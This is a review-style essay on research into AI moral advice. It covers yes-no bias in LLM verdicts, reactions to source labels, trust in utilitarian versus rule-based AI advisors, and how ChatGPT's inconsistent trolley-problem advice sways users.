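Ratings alone cannot establish whether Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, was right when he told Scientific American that LLMs' moral reasoning is much better than the average person's. Aharoni and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted court briefs citing cases that an LLM had invented. The lawyers found the text convincing enough to use, but anyone could have discovered the error by looking up the cases. Moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers, so researchers can't check in the same way whether the passages people rate highly are right.

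They can, however, check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Cheung, Maier and Lieder did this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Dolan reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025) that they found models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas. The models also answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical.

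Suppose one person asks a chatbot whether it approves of a doctor helping a dying patient to end her life, and another asks whether it opposes this. If the chatbot answers "no" to both, it gives them opposite impressions of its view. That is a problem whatever one thinks of assisted dying. But each person sees only one answer, and a chatbot can give a thoughtful explanation for either, so both explanations might get high ratings in a blind comparison.

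Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measures the problem with two probabilities. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a model supports a course of action when it has to say "yes" to do so, and *p*₂ the probability when it has to say "no". The model's stance and its bias are then

stance = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 and bias = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

A model that always supports the action has a stance of 1 and a bias of 0. A model that always says "no" has *p*₁ = 0 and *p*₂ = 1, which gives a stance of 0 and a bias of −1, so its answers don't show whether it supports the action.

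Huang asked ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about 1.35 million questions based on 20 established dilemmas. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" was listed first. A tendency to answer "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a tendency to choose the last option accounted for −0.21. Listing "no" first would therefore reduce the bias to about −0.49. Turning reasoning on reduced the overall bias by 0.70.

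Other researchers have found that superficial changes affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that models' moral judgments could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers an earlier generation of models, found that they were biased towards answering "no" whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

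A small bias on Huang's measure doesn't guarantee consistency either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, scored only −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model showed a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. It tended to approve when asked about approving and to oppose when asked about opposing. In a yes-or-no question, a pull towards the word "no" can hide this pull towards affirming.

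The inconsistency mostly disappeared when Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify the decisions. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers. The decisions also correlated strongly with the views the models had expressed on rating scales, with a median correlation of 0.87. The inconsistency is therefore a weaker objection to the advice used in blind comparisons, which is nearly always free text. It still matters to people who ask a chatbot for a one-word answer and to researchers who infer a model's values from yes-or-no questions.

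Huang did not retest the preference for inaction. A reader who is advised to leave things alone may find the advice prudent, and would have to see many answers to notice that the chatbot nearly always leans that way. The preference is also harder to classify as a flaw, because many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, a principle found in some moral theories. Calling it a mistake therefore means taking a side in ethics, whereas a model that answers "no" to both questions about the doctor can be faulted on logic alone. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more broadly that such biases often serve people well, and that deciding which ones a model should keep is itself an ethical choice.

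### Style as part of good advice

Style can be part of an answer's quality as well as something that gets in the way of measuring it. Howe and colleagues let ChatGPT choose the length of its answers in their first survey because they considered this part of the task. They point out that a very short reply may seem curt and a very long one may bore the reader. Tone matters in a similar way. Someone who writes to a columnist after betraying a friend has to understand the advice and be able to bear hearing it, and a correct verdict in muddled or contemptuous prose may do them no good. If so, raters who reward clarity and care are not making a mistake, because both help make advice good.

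This seems right for advice, which aims to help someone, but less so for a bare verdict, because kind wording doesn't make a verdict more correct. It is also unclear who should judge the replies. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' raters were onlookers, and the researchers warn that their findings may not apply to the people receiving the sympathy. The person in trouble may find a reply formulaic even if it looks caring to a stranger.

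The argument is also stronger for some features of style than for others. Clear writing makes an argument easier to follow and its mistakes easier to notice, but warmth and an impressive vocabulary may make bad advice more attractive as well as good advice. Researchers could test this without an answer key by using flaws that almost everyone would recognise, such as getting the facts of the case wrong or forgetting someone the decision would harm. They would write sound and flawed versions of the same advice, each in both plain and polished prose. If raters penalised the flaw just as heavily in the polished version, the polish would be harmless and might even be a merit. If they penalised it less, the polish would be helping to hide the flaw.

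## What changes when people know the advice comes from an AI

Blind comparisons hide the source of the advice, but chatbot users almost always know they are talking to a machine. Years before chatbots could write moral advice, psychologists found that many people object to machines making moral decisions at all.

### The aversion to machines that decide

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, some participants read about a person making a life-and-death decision and others read about a computer making it. They then rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that person or computer to decide. For driving decisions that could kill someone, the average rating was 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for a computer program. For parole decisions, it was 3.42 for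 a committee and 1.80 for a supercomputer.

Participants might have expected the machines to decide badly, so in later studies the researchers told them how the decisions turned out. In one story, a car has hit a child named Jason, and an operation could save him from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. Participants rated the computer lower than the doctor both when Jason died (1.91 versus 2.81) and when he recovered completely (2.71 versus 3.43).

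Bigman and Gray attribute the gap in permissibility to a belief that moral decisions require a full mind, with both agency (the capacity to think and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel). Participants rated CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the parole committee. Differences like these statistically accounted for part of the gap in some studies, and in others no reliable gap remained after accounting for them. This evidence is correlational, and someone who dislikes the idea of a computer judging prisoners may rate its mind lower for that reason. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran another study about a human officer, Colonel Jones, who decided on a drone strike, and varied how well he could think and feel. Participants found it less permissible for him to make the decision when he had less of either capacity.

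The aversion was hard to reduce. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it claim emotions raised its experience score from 1.14 to 1.95, but people did not reliably rate its making the decision as more permissible. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unsettled people. A better track record helped only when people could compare the computer with the doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer to decide, and 72% chose it when its success rate was 95%. When each participant rated only one of them, the higher success rate made no reliable difference.

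In the result most relevant to advice, 100 participants chose who should decide about Jason's operation. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with a recommendation from the computer. Most were therefore willing to have the computer consulted, as long as a person had the final say.

Every decision in the studies had moral stakes, so the aversion may extend to machines deciding anything important. The computers in the stories also gave no reasons, whereas a chatbot gives reasons that a reader can judge.

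### Before and after reading the advice

Meincke and colleagues tested whether reading an AI's reasons makes a difference. In their second study, they randomly assigned 642 laypeople to one of three groups, and each person considered five dilemmas from The Ethicist.

| What participants saw | What they chose | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whom they would rather get advice from, a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% |
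| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with source labels | Which advice was more useful to the letter writer | 53.2% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, without labels | Which advice was more useful to the letter writer | 46.3% |

The preference for the human was 72.6% among people who had read no advice and 53.2% among people who had read labelled advice, a difference of 19.4 percentage points. It was another 6.9 points lower, at 46.3%, when the labels were removed. Meincke and colleagues interpret the 19.4-point difference mainly as algorithm aversion fading once people see how good the AI's advice is.

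The groups are hard to compare because they were asked different questions as well as given different information. Participants who saw only the dilemma said whom they would want to hear from, while the others compared two texts. A person can sensibly want to take a family problem to a human and still find ChatGPT's paragraph more useful. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that they had originally registered a slightly different wording for the groups who read the advice.

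In Howe and colleagues' surveys of advice columns, most participants still wanted a human to answer their own questions after preferring ChatGPT's answers, which suggests that the wording of the question matters a lot. So the 19.4 points may come as much from the new question as from the advice. To find out, researchers would have to let people read the labelled advice and then ask whom they would want to hear from next time.

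The 6.9-point difference is much easier to interpret, because both groups read the same texts and answered the same question. The odds of choosing GPT-4's advice were 1.38 times as high without labels as with them (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.73). This fits the definition of algorithm aversion, since people who did not know the source found the two advisers' texts about equally useful. But the aversion was mild. Even with labels, the preference for Appiah's advice was not reliably different from an even split.

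The design may also have made participants more accepting of the AI's advice than they would be in everyday life. They saw the two texts side by side, and Bigman and Gray's participants gave a machine credit for its skill only in a direct comparison. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister usually has no ethicist's answer to compare with the chatbot's.

### A penalty for the AI or a bonus for the human

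The same participants also rated each piece of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. Meincke and colleagues' statistical model implies these averages:

| Advice by | Without labels | With labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appiah | 4.94 | 5.18 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 5.05 | 4.90 | −0.15 |

The labels seem to have helped Appiah somewhat more than they hurt GPT-4, whose change was not statistically reliable by itself. The analysis was exploratory, so this is only a hint, but it agrees with *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment in which people judged comments with randomly assigned labels. Among those who remembered their label correctly, the average overall evaluation was 3.90 for comments labelled as human, 3.14 for comments labelled as AI and 3.02 for comments with no label. The unlabelled comments scored no higher than the AI-labelled ones, which suggests that the AI label did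 not put people off, although readers may have suspected that an AI wrote the unlabelled comments anyway.

Part of Appiah's gain may also come from his standing as an expert. If the label had named an ordinary friend, the human advice might have gained less, or nothing.

Learning what an AI can do may also lower people's opinion of human advice. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told Penn Today that he used to love The Ethicist but stopped reading it after the experiment because he might as well ask ChatGPT. According to Terwiesch, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average" through its broad training.

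### Believing that an AI wrote it

Outside experiments, moral arguments often come with no label, and readers guess who wrote them. In *A moral Turing test*, Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri studied how these guesses relate to whether readers agree with the argument. They used 60 scenarios of three kinds. Some had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm was indirect, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The rest were "personal" dilemmas, where the harm was direct, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

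The researchers collected answers with short justifications from 30 people and from two versions of GPT-3.5 (davinci-002 and davinci-003). They showed these to 153 raters, who knew that some came from an AI. The raters guessed the source of each answer, earning a five-cent bonus for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the AI was davinci-002 and 71% when it was davinci-003.

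Raters showed no overall preference for the answers that humans had actually written. They agreed more with the human answers in scenarios without moral stakes, equally with human and AI answers in impersonal dilemmas, and more with the AI answers in personal dilemmas, though this last difference was reliable only for davinci-003. But in all three groups of scenarios, raters agreed less with answers they believed the AI had written.

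Garcia and colleagues use the term "paradox of authorship" for people's tendency to favour the AI's moral reasoning in hard cases while denying that an AI produced it. The pattern is less clear when the models are considered separately. In personal dilemmas, raters reliably preferred davinci-003's answers but showed almost no bias against answers they believed it had written. They did not reliably prefer davinci-002's answers, but they were biased against answers they attributed to it.

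A belief effect could still have been present for davinci-003 and cancelled out. Let *s* be how much more people agree with AI-written answers than with human ones when they believe the same thing about the source. Let *b* be how much more they agree with answers they believe are an AI's, when the true source is the same. If half the answers are the AI's and a share *p* of guesses is right for each source, sorting answers by believed source gives a difference of

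*b* + (2*p* − 1)*s*.

With *p* = 0.71, this is *b* + 0.42*s*. If raters preferred the AI's answers, *s* is positive, so a total near zero means that *b* is about −0.42*s*. Most of the answers that raters attributed to the AI were the AI's, so the quality they saw in them could have offset a dislike of the supposed author.

### Why a belief is not a label

Randomly assigned labels are unrelated to the text or the reader, but raters in Garcia and colleagues' experiment formed their own beliefs about the source by reading the same text they were agreeing or disagreeing with. The link between belief and agreement could therefore have come about in several ways.

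Garcia and colleagues favour the idea that raters see humans as their own group and AI as an outsider, and so judge an argument more harshly once they think a machine made it. But raters' reactions to an argument could also shape their beliefs about who wrote it. A rater might read that a doctor may kill one patient to save five others, find this appalling, and conclude that no person would have written it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) raises the same possibility for art, where people who like a picture may take that as evidence that a human made it. That would link liking to believed authorship even among people who have nothing against AI art. Garcia and colleagues' raters had a financial incentive to use every clue, including their own reaction.

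The wording of a text might affect both answers. In Garcia and colleagues' data, words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", were associated with disagreement. Some of these words also led raters to suspect an AI, although the models were no more inclined than the human writers to sacrifice one person for several. Readers may therefore disagree with someone who writes "it would save five lives" and also mistake that person for an AI, without either reaction causing the other.

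The researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten davinci-002's answers and add a few spelling mistakes, then showed them to 77 new raters. Correct guesses about the source fell below 60% for personal dilemmas, but raters still agreed less with answers they thought were an AI's. This result could reflect a bias against AI or a tendency to assume that answers they disagreed with came from an AI.

According to the article's abstract, length, typing errors and first-person pronouns influenced both detection and agreement. In the detailed results, however, these features reliably predicted guesses about the source, but only first-person pronouns were reliably linked with agreement, and only in the rewritten set. The team did not preregister its analyses and warns that results from GPT-3.5 may not hold for newer models.

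Experiments that label advice at random can test whether the stated source changes people's judgment, and they suggest that it does, modestly. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people read relationship advice written by humans or by an LLM and labelled, sometimes falsely, as human or AI. In one of the two experiments, advice labelled as human scored 3.91 for quality and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60. But advice actually written by an LLM scored higher than human-written advice for showing an understanding of the other person's feelings, at 4.17 against 3.50. Actual and believed source also had opposite effects in the study by Garcia and colleagues. Here, because the labels were random, the label's effect cannot be explained by readers assuming that bad advice came from a machine.

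The effect also appears outside moral judgments. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared literary style exercises, and the share choosing a text was 13.7 percentage points higher when it was labeled as human-written than when the same text was labeled as AI-written. Meincke and colleagues found an effect of 6.9 points, but they compared true labels with no labels. If false labels had moved their participants equally far in the opposite direction, the difference between true and false labels would have been 13.8 points, about the same as in the literary study. A label that lowers trust does not necessarily reduce the advice's influence, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found.

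### Cadets and a robot advisor

All of these participants judged strangers' texts in a single sitting. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets, 19 years old on average, who had each worked with the same advisor for three months. In a military strategy course, the cadets ran simulated missions with an advisor that gathered intelligence and analysed threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of them a humanoid robot and 21 a human.

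At the end, each cadet faced a hypothetical war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from all the soldiers dying (6 million deaths) to all the civilians dying (4 million). After making a first choice, the cadet received written advice from the assistant to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and chose again. The cadet then received the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and chose a last time.

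After the advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer (49%), as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%). The groups were small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 25 percentage points in the human's favour to 27 in the robot's, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable effect of the source. The study also had no group without advice, but the advice probably mattered, because every cadet who changed after the opposite recommendation moved towards saving civilians.

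The cadets explained their later choices in writing, and those advised by a robot often doubted that such a thing could give moral advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another said that it was a program that saw only the end goal, and a third called it useful for intelligence but not for advice. After three months of competent help, that last cadet trusted the robot's ability but not its integrity, a distinction also made by questionnaires that score capacity trust and moral trust separately. The complaints also resemble Bigman and Gray's account, in which a machine seems able to calculate but not to feel what a decision means.

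In Tossell and colleagues' study, 8 of the 41 cadets with a robot advisor (20%) mentioned trusting or distrusting it after the advice to minimise total deaths, compared with 3 of the 21 with a human advisor (14%). These counts only weakly support their report that trust came up far more often among cadets with a robot. The two groups differed more in what they wrote about trust than in how many cadets mentioned it.

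Some of the distrust may have been a reaction to the recommendation itself. Myers and Everett found in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people expect AI advisors to put the greatest total good first, and advice to let every civilian die to reduce the death toll fits that expectation. But when the human advisor gave the same advice, the cadets who received it disagreed in more ordinary terms. One wrote, "He's an idiot," but none questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning.

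## Which kinds of moral reasoning people trust in an AI

The cadets' robot gave utilitarian advice when it recommended letting every civilian die to keep the death toll as low as possible. Utilitarians hold that only consequences matter, so the right act is the one that does the most good overall, whoever benefits. Deontologists, who defend rule-based ethics, reply that people also have rights and duties, so killing an innocent person can be wrong even when it would save others. People may trust an AI advisor more when it uses one of these kinds of reasoning than when it uses the other.

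### The switch and the footbridge

The boxcar dilemmas in Garcia and colleagues' experiment are versions of two cases philosophers often use to contrast these views. In the switch case, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track with one. In the footbridge case, someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The cases are alike by a simple utilitarian calculation, since each trades one life for five. A rule against killing counts more clearly against the push, because the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley. The death on the side track is a side effect, since diverting the trolley would save the five even if that track were empty. People are more willing to approve of the switch than of the push.

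People also judge each other by their answers to these cases. In 2016 Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found that people trusted someone who would push the man less than someone who refused. They found this both in questionnaires and in a game where players decided whether to trust another player with money. Other teams have since found the same thing, including in a study across 22 countries.

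Myers and Everett discuss two explanations for why people trust utilitarians less. One is that refusing to push someone to their death signals a commitment to other people, whereas someone who would kill you to save more people is a risky friend. In line with this, people distrusted a utilitarian less if he said he had found the decision very hard. The other explanation is predictability, since people know what to expect from someone who follows the rule "do not kill", while a utilitarian's decision depends on the circumstances. One team found that the trust gap disappeared when they made utilitarians seem more predictable. But predictability can't be all that matters, because people in the 2016 research preferred someone who respected others' wishes to someone who followed rules regardless of the harm.

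Neither explanation clearly applies to an AI. Nobody is choosing it as a friend, and people may already expect a computer to calculate. But people might find an AI's advice to kill more worrying if the advice lets the person who follows it avoid responsibility.

### The same advice from a human and an AI

Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first study, 1,008 participants read about either human experts or AI systems that give moral advice. Each participant considered two dilemmas and gave their own judgment before seeing what an advisor recommended. In one dilemma, killing someone was the means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find people hiding in a cellar. In the other, the death was a side effect of saving others, such as redirecting poisonous gas from a room with several patients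 into a room with one.

In one dilemma, an advisor recommended the sacrifice because it "would bring about better consequences overall". In the other, another advisor rejected it because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. The human and AI advisors used the same words.

Participants trusted the AI advisors less than human ones, were less willing to rely on them for other issues, and would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. The gap in trust was not large, though it was wider when the death was a side effect. Participants tended to rate even the AI above the midpoint of the trust scale, so "distrust" here means less trust than in a human.

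Participants trusted the utilitarian advisors less than the rule-based ones when the death was a means, but more when it was a side effect. This largely matches what participants thought should be done, so the researchers controlled for how far each participant agreed with the advice, scored from −3 to +3. At the same level of agreement, participants still trusted the rule-based advisors slightly more in both kinds of dilemma.

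Study 2, with 1,030 participants, added impartial beneficence, a part of utilitarianism that involves no killing. It holds that a stranger's welfare counts as much as a friend's. In one dilemma, an engineer had planned to spend a week building houses for charity, but the engineer's mother was lonely and housebound after an operation. In another, a father could give his savings to an effective charity abroad or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

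| Kind of dilemma | Participants who favoured the utilitarian option | Utilitarian penalty after allowing for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Death as a side effect (Study 1) | 70% | Small |
| Death as a means (Study 1) | 42% | Small |
| Death as a means (Study 2) | 45% | Small |
| Strangers or people close to you (Study 2) | 22% | None detected |

Participants trusted advisors less for recommending that strangers be put first, apparently because the participants disagreed with the advice. They also trusted advisors less for recommending a killing, and disagreement only partly explained this. Still, trust was much more strongly related to agreement with the advice (standardised coefficients of 0.48 to 0.63) than to the kind of advice given (about 0.1).

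The result for impartial beneficence also bears on how people see an AI advisor's role. In earlier research, people who put the greater good before their own circle seemed worse friends but better political leaders. Participants did not trust the AI more for favouring strangers, though they might have if they had thought of it as an impartial official.

### Whether the penalty is larger for AI

Utilitarian advice did not reliably harm an AI's reputation more than a human's in either study, though readers of the University of Kent's summary of this research, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, could easily conclude that it did. The only reliable difference was a larger penalty for the human, found for the killing dilemmas in Study 2 with agreement taken into account (*p* = 0.019). The other estimates for trust also show a larger penalty for the human, but none of these differences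 is reliable.

So the AI lost some trust for being an AI and some for recommending the sacrifice, and the two losses roughly added together. Myers and Everett suggest that this could even make AI advisors useful. If mentioning a utilitarian option hurts a person's social standing, an AI might be better placed to point out one that deserves consideration.

### What people expect an AI to recommend

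People may penalise a utilitarian AI less because they expect it to be utilitarian. In Study 2, rule-based advice surprised participants more when it came from an AI, and utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from a human.

Two smaller studies examined these expectations in reverse, by showing people patterns of advice and asking who might have given them. In Study 3b, 377 participants read about James, whose colleagues will die in an explosion unless he kills one of them. In the original version, he would save five people. Another version replaced James with a woman, Julie, which should make no moral difference, and a third raised the number saved to about 1,000.

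Participants compared four advisors: one that always recommended the killing, one that never did, one that switched to recommending it when it would save 1,000 people, and one that changed its recommendation only when a character named James was replaced by one named Julie. Participants had the most trust in the advisor that never recommended killing and the least in the one that changed its recommendation for Julie. Trust in the advisor that responded to the number of lives was not reliably higher than trust in the one that always recommended killing, although many ethicists would regard responding to the number of lives as a virtue.

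Participants gave these ratings before the researchers mentioned AI, so the ratings concern moral reasoning in general. The researchers then told participants that at least one advisor was based on AI and asked which was most likely to be the AI. 48.5% chose the advisor that always recommended killing, nearly twice the 25% expected from guessing. The most common choice for the human, at 38.2%, was the advisor that never recommended killing.

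Study 3a, which gave 189 participants the crying-baby dilemma, had no advisor who always recommended killing. Participants thought the AI was most likely to be the advisor whose recommendation changed when the killer used a pillow instead of his hand. People may therefore think of a machine as either coldly consistent or erratic, and favour the first idea when both are available.

Studies 1 and 2 also asked whether participants expected to agree with the advisor on a different moral problem. The more they agreed with a human's advice, the more they expected to agree with that person again, but this did not hold for the AI. Myers and Everett conclude that people treat good advice from an AI as more of a fluke. Some of the cadets reacted similarly. Tossell and colleagues report that one cadet granted that the robot probably had decent information behind its suggestion but still did not completely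 trust its moral reasoning.

One simple explanation is that people expect AI to be utilitarian. Someone who rejects smothering the baby, and hears an AI reject it too, may assume that the AI will go back to choosing whatever saves the most lives next time. If so, the effect should be weak or absent among people who favour the sacrifice, because a utilitarian AI would keep agreeing with them. If it is neither, people probably doubt that an AI understands why its advice was good.

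### A robot in a coal mine

An experiment with a robot advisor seems at first to contradict the penalty for utilitarian advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Nichole Starr, Bertram Malle and Tom Williams described a train with failed brakes that will kill four miners unless a repairman switches it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. The repairman asks his assistant, either a human or a robot, what to do. Earlier experiments had found that people blame robots more than humans for failing to intervene in such cases. The researchers tested whether the same applies to a robot that only gives advice.

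Participants trusted the assistant more for recommending the switch than for advising against it, with averages of 4.66 and 3.92 on a scale from 0 to 7. This was true of both humans and robots. The averages for blame and for capacity trust, which covers reliability and competence, differed more between the two:

| Assistant and advice | Blame (0–10) | Capacity trust (0–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, switch the train | 3.30 | 4.66 |
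| Human, do not switch | 3.39 | 4.19 |
| Robot, switch the train | 4.16 | 5.15 |
| Robot, do not switch | 5.26 | 3.86 |

The advice affected the robot's perceived competence more than the human's. The robot seemed more competent than the human when recommending the switch and less competent when recommending inaction. On moral trust, the robot scored lower overall (3.66 against 4.55), and the evidence suggested that this gap did not depend on the advice. A robot that counts lives correctly may therefore seem competent without seeming like a good moral advisor.

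Differences between the dilemmas explain most of the conflict with Myers and Everett. The miner's death is a side effect, as in the switch case, where Myers and Everett's participants also trusted utilitarian advisors more before the analysis controlled for whether they agreed with the advice. People seem to approve of utilitarian advice when they accept the sacrifice, and to distrust it most when it requires using someone's death as a means to an end.

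The comparison between human and robot is less reliable. Of the 370 people who read about a robot, Starr and colleagues excluded 38.9% for rejecting the idea that a robot could deserve blame. They also excluded people from both groups for other reasons. The remaining people in the robot group were unusually willing to treat a machine as a moral agent, which might have led them to judge its mistakes more harshly or its competence more generously.

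### Reasons, verdicts and rules

In these experiments, each recommendation came with the same kind of reason, so an advisor who favoured killing also talked about the greater good. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They measured the values of 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. For example, a participant who cared most about the people close to her might be asked whether to give up time with her children for a promotion. One advisor would tell her to keep the family time because her children need her. Another would give the same recommendation but argue that refusing now would leave her free for a bigger offer later. The third would tell her to take the promotion because the money would help her care for her family.

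When asked whom they would consult, participants most often chose the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). It led the advisor that recommended their preferred decision based on values they didn't share by 10.1 percentage points, and the advisor that matched on both by 8.3. People may have wanted to hear a case against their own inclination if it appealed to something they cared about. However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from a values questionnaire, so the advice may not have opposed what every participant wanted, and some may have favoured the promotion all along.

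The preference weakened when participants imagined using the advisors for new tasks, and they no longer consistently favoured any one advisor. For consultation, 12% wanted none of the advisors, compared with 38% for letting an advisor act on their behalf.

People are more comfortable with an AI that applies rules someone else has set. For example, an AI might check a clothing company's suppliers against a ban on forced labour, without deciding whether forced labour is wrong. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI more favourably than humans in this role. Participants credited the AI with having no ulterior motives, but often suspected that humans had them.

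Even when the AI in Myers and Everett's studies quoted the rule against killing, people trusted it less than a human who quoted the same rule. Someone has to decide that the rule outweighs the lives at stake in the cellar, and people prefer to leave that kind of judgment to a person. An AI's lack of selfish motives is also not much of an advantage, because a human ethicist advising on a stranger's dilemma has little to gain from the answer either.

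### Warm and competent chatbots

The advisors in most of these experiments had no personality and gave a sentence or two of advice. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao gave their advisor a personality in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate* (2026), an experiment described by PsyPost. They had 447 people in China chat with a bot about stress for about six minutes. The bot was warm with some participants, using emojis and expressions of care, and formal and efficient with others. Participants then read a dilemma that involved either lives at stake or less serious harm, and the bot gave a scripted answer that was either utilitarian or rule-based.

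Tone alone made little difference to how far people thought the bot could make moral choices or feel moral emotions, but tone and situation together did. People tended to find the warm bot more trustworthy and more capable of moral feeling when the stakes were low, but they attributed more moral agency and emotion to the formal bot when lives were at stake, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice.

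People also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the bot when it accepted harm to one person to save several. Zhang suggests that they heard concern for the people it would save. This implies that utilitarian advice does not always sound cold, but the finding is about the emotion people saw in the bot, not how much they trusted it. Zhang's participants were mostly young, urban and well educated, while Myers and Everett's were British and read advice from an unfamiliar system without talking to it first. Either of these might explain why the results differ.

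### Seeing a mind in the machine

Bigman and Gray argued that people object to machines making moral decisions partly because they don't see machines as having full minds. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities. They placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants for agency, and rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

In a survey of 758 people by Liew and colleagues, respondents who found chatbots more human-like or lifelike tended to see them as having more agency, meaning intentions and the ability to act independently. Those who saw more agency tended to rate the chatbots as more moral. Once agency was accounted for, seeing chatbots as human-like or lifelike had no reliable link with rating them as moral.

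The researchers calculate the strength of such a route by multiplying the coefficients of its two steps. For seeming lifelike, the step to agency had a coefficient of 0.333 and the step from agency to morality 0.277, so the indirect link is 0.333 × 0.277 ≈ 0.09. For seeming human-like, it is 0.145 × 0.277 ≈ 0.04. Both links are weak; for example, someone who found chatbots one standard deviation more lifelike would be expected to rate them only 0.09 standard deviations more moral by this route.

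The survey was cross-sectional and the advice was imaginary, so these links are only associations. Someone might credit chatbots with intentions because they already think chatbots give good moral guidance. About 94% of the respondents were university students, most of them aged 18 to 20. Seeing a chatbot as moral is also not the same as trusting it. When Liew and colleagues added respondents' general trust in AI to their model, it did not reliably predict how moral respondents thought chatbots were.

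There is better evidence that perceived intelligence leads people to see a machine as moral, a link that also appeared in the survey. Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In some, people rated an AI, read about a breakthrough that made it far more intelligent, and rated it again. The second time, they rated it as more moral, although they had learned nothing about its values, and also as more dangerous. One pilot conveyed the AI's intelligence through a breakthrough in vaccine research, which might have made the AI seem benevolent as well as clever.

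It is less clear whether seeing more mind or morality in a machine leads people to trust it. In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks tested whether people meeting a humanoid robot for the first time judge its mind, morality and trustworthiness together, as a kind of mental shortcut. These judgments went together in one study, but the pattern was unstable across all three studies.

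## Whether people follow moral advice they say they distrust

In several experiments, people followed an AI's moral advice about as much as a human's, even when they rated the AI as less trustworthy.

### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time and varied only the wording. ChatGPT sometimes gave arguments for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

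The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed each participant a transcript with one of them, and then either the switch or the footbridge dilemma. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot", and others that it came from a moral advisor.

Participants who read advice in favour of the sacrifice were more likely to call it right, in both dilemmas and whichever source the advice was attributed to. In the footbridge dilemma, where most people normally object to pushing the man, the advice changed which answer the majority gave.

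Krügel and colleagues describe the advice as having almost the same effect whether or not participants knew it came from ChatGPT. This fits their results for the switch dilemma (*p* = 0.62). In the footbridge dilemma, knowing the source may have slightly weakened the advice's influence, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054).

The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents but analysed only 767 of them (41%), because the rest failed a question about who had advised them or what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion in advance, and someone who missed the label can't react to it. But the people who remained had paid attention to the advice, so the results may exaggerate its influence on a typical reader. The exclusions could also have hidden an effect of the label, because any participants who skimmed the answer because they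 distrusted ChatGPT probably failed the questions.

Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Yet the judgments participants said they would have made without it still depended on which advice they had read, so they had been unable to discount it. Only 67% thought other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

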